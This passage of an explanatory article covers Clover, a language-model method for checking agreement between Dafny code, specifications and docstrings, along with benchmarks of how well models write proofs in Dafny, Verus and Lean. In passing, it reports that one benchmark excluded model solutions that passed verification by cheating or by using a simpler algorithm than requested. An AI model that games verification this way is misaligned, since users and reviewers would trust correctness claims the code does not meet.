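|---|---|---|
| Code, from the specification | 88% | 95% |
| Code, from the docstring | 82% | 93% |
| A specification, from the docstring | 85% | 88% |
| A docstring, from the code | 97% | 100% |
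| A docstring, from the specification | 100% | 100% |

At k = 10, every failure came from a test in which GPT-4 had to write Dafny. None came from tests in which it had to write English, although the lenient docstring comparison made those easier to pass. Seven of the eight rejected programs failed the test that rebuilds a specification from the docstring.

Much of that Dafny was invalid. Sun and colleagues used version 4.0.0, and GPT-4 often wrote in the style of older versions. It ended clauses with semicolons and stated that arrays must not be null, which Dafny no longer requires. It also left out required clauses, such as `reads`, which names the memory that a piece of code reads, and `modifies`, which names the memory it changes. GPT-4 almost always omitted the `reads` clause on its first try. It could often add the missing clause after seeing the compiler's error message, so the three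 tries within each attempt made a real difference.

The likely cause is a shortage of training data. As a rough comparison, a GitHub search that Breen, Letson and colleagues ran in June 2026 for *AxDafny* (2026) returned about 400 million Python files and 120,000 Dafny files.

CodeLlama-34b, an open model, got only 2 of the 60 correct programs through all six checks. 48 programs passed the check that required it to describe a specification in English, but only 2 passed the one that required it to write a specification from a docstring. Sun and colleagues briefly tried several other open models and found most very weak at this kind of work too.

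### When Dafny cannot prove that two specifications match

Sometimes GPT-4 rebuilt a specification correctly and Dafny could not confirm it. A script fills in a template for the equivalence lemmas. The one about postconditions, which covers only inputs that meet the preconditions, has this form:

`post_original(a,m) <==> post_gen(a,m)`

The arrow means "if and only if". The template leaves the body of each lemma empty, so Dafny has to find the proof without hints, which it did for maxArray.

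Clover treats every failed proof as a mismatch, even when the specifications agree. This happened with only_once, a program that reports whether a value appears exactly once in an array. The original and rebuilt postconditions described the same property, but Dafny could not prove that they were equivalent. To see how this can happen, suppose one specification counts the occurrences of the value and requires the count to be 1, while another requires one position to hold the value and every other position to hold something else. A person can see that these agree, but a proof has to connect the count to the positions, and the solver may not find that argument by itself.

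Statements about "every element" or "some element" are a common source of such failures, because the solver has to select which elements to consider and its rules for doing so are unreliable. *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from Clover's, gives an example from Verus, which uses the same kind of solver. The example program finds the largest number in a list, and its loop invariant is wrong for lists of negative numbers. Verus turned the proof into a 7,083-line query, for which the solver returned "unknown". The error message reported only that the invariant was not satisfied at the end of the loop. A programmer can't tell from such a message whether the invariant is false or just hard to prove.

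A present-day model could try to fill in the empty lemma bodies in Clover's template, which might let Dafny prove cases like only_once. Clover would still not accept unequal specifications, provided that Dafny checked the proof and the model could not add unproved assumptions.

### How many model calls one program needs

The Clover algorithm allows up to 21 model calls per program at k = 1. This is the writer's own count, made up of:

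- nine calls to rebuild code or specifications, with three tries in each of three tests;
- six calls to write docstrings, three in each of two tests;
- six calls to compare those docstrings with the original.

At k = 10, Clover makes at most 210 language-model calls per program. At k = 1, an easy program needs about 11, if all the Dafny compiles on the first try and the first docstring in each set matches. Clover runs the Dafny proof first, so a program that fails it uses no calls. These counts exclude generating the program.

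### What experienced Dafny users report

Real software changes, unlike the programs in CloverBench, and its proofs have to change with it. Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 14 Dafny users, for about an hour each, between September 2024 and March 2025 for *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development* (2025). All had worked on a Dafny project of more than 500 lines, and half on one of at least 10,000 lines.

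One participant said that "very, very little goes through with literally zero proof" in Dafny, which is supposed to find proofs automatically. In one participant's example, Dafny could not prove that a method multiplying a price by a percentage never gives a negative result. The programmer had to supply a hint, in effect that multiplying two non-negative numbers gives a non-negative number. Another participant recalled needing about 50 such hints at a single point in a proof. Mugnier and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the proof code was ten times as long as the program.

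Participants also described finished proofs that stopped working after a small, unrelated change to the code, an update to Dafny or its solver, or a move to another computer. These fragile proofs seriously delayed three participants, one of whom spent a month refactoring. Three others had never had the problem, probably because their proofs were simple. Splitting a proof into small parts makes it more stable, but each new part needs its own specification.

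Verification also adds work to code review, because one change can affect the specification, the Dafny code and the version translated into a language such as Java. Reviewers mostly skip the proofs, which Dafny has already checked, and concentrate on the specifications.

Seven participants said the translated code was slow. The *AxDafny* experiments support this. Breen and colleagues had verified solutions to 75 easy competition problems, but only 32 passed the original tests after translation into Python. The rest ran out of time or memory, partly because of the translation and partly because the model had used methods that were easier to verify.

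The same users also reported substantial benefits. When they changed the code, they could see from failed proofs which behaviour the change had affected. They could also optimise aggressively without fear of breaking anything, and two participants removed run-time checks that a precondition had made unnecessary. Much of the effort was needed before the first verified version was in use, and these benefits came afterwards.

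Mugnier and colleagues found their participants through Dafny's maintainers, personal contacts and referrals, so they probably missed people who had tried Dafny and given up. The interviews are good evidence of what goes wrong in large projects, but they don't measure how many hours verification adds or how often the benefits are worth the extra time.

### Clover with Verus

Sun and colleagues reply that Clover can use any verifier of this type, not only Dafny. To test this, they wrote 41 correct programs in Verus and ran the same six checks. Because the Verus specification format was very new, they began each prompt with a few examples of its syntax. Clover accepted 32 of the 41 programs at k = 1 and 36 at k = 10. The five it still rejected all failed the docstring-to-specification check.

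The 88% acceptance rate with Verus is close to the 87% with Dafny, but the Verus set leaves out both sorting programs. It also has no incorrect programs, so the trial doesn't measure false acceptances. Switching to Verus doesn't remove the difficulties of verification, because it often needs more proof work than Dafny and its solver can also fail to prove true statements.

### How well models write proofs now

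GPT-4's difficulties with Dafny are a poor guide to current models. *A benchmark for vericoding* tested nine models from 2025 in Dafny, Verus and Lean.

The tasks in that benchmark differ between languages. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by using matching specifications for 77 classical algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Its scores exclude solutions that passed verification only by cheating or by using a simpler algorithm than requested.

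| Study and model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A benchmark for vericoding*, best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| *A benchmark for vericoding*, any of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.3 Codex | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

Dafny is the easiest in every row. Its numbers have no size limit, whereas Verus has to handle the fixed-size numbers of real Rust programs. In Lean, the model has to write much more of the proof itself, but the proof then depends on a small, trusted checker. Dafny's proofs depend on a large solver with a history of bugs.

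Other results in Verus and Lean are much higher, so the low figures don't show a fixed limit. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 94% on VeruSAGE-Bench, which uses Verus but asks only for proofs. For Lean, Zhao and colleagues cite a report by the company Harmonic that its prover Aristotle produced proofs for 96.8% of VERINA. Of the 43 whole Lean repositories in *Vero*, however, Ye and colleagues found 10 that no agent could complete, even with the code supplied.

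### Which costs have fallen

Dafny's syntax is much less of an obstacle for newer models than it was for GPT-4. In the *AlgoVeri* tests, Gemini 3 Flash fixed most of its Dafny syntax and type errors in the first few rounds of feedback, and its remaining errors were mainly failed proofs. In Verus, syntax errors persisted through all 15 rounds. None of these studies reran Clover, so they don't show its current false rejection rate, but fewer correct Dafny programs should now fail because of bad syntax.

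Writing loop invariants and other proof hints has also become easier to automate. DafnyBench tests whether a model can restore the missing hints in 782 programs, some of them from CloverBench. The best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for a single model in September 2025. In June 2026 AxDafny, which uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 92.7%.

Recent work in mathematics is further evidence that proofs are becoming easier to produce. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and Axiom Math's agents wrote one of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. In both cases, mathematicians had long agreed on the statement to be proved.

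Software projects seldom start with an agreed statement of what the code should do, and getting specifications right has become easier, but less so than writing proofs. *A benchmark for vericoding* reports that in a sample of successful solutions, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. The ten-step workflow in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) has Claude Code write the specifications, code and proofs, but still includes human review.

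Proofs of true statements also still fail. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) used Claude and Verus to specify and verify a doubly linked list, in which each item points to both its neighbours. Claude reduced the unproved assumptions from 75 to 11 but could not remove the rest. It reasoned for a couple of hours, and the user had to point out things it had missed. One recurring difficulty was that the solver could not always use a true invariant.

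Model calls have become cheaper for some tasks, but the best results still require many calls. Yang and colleagues report that EXVERUS repairs Verus proofs for about $0.04 per task, less than a quarter of the cost of the previous best system. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% of 250 competition problems in Dafny with one attempt per problem, while AxDafny solved 56.4% with up to 20.
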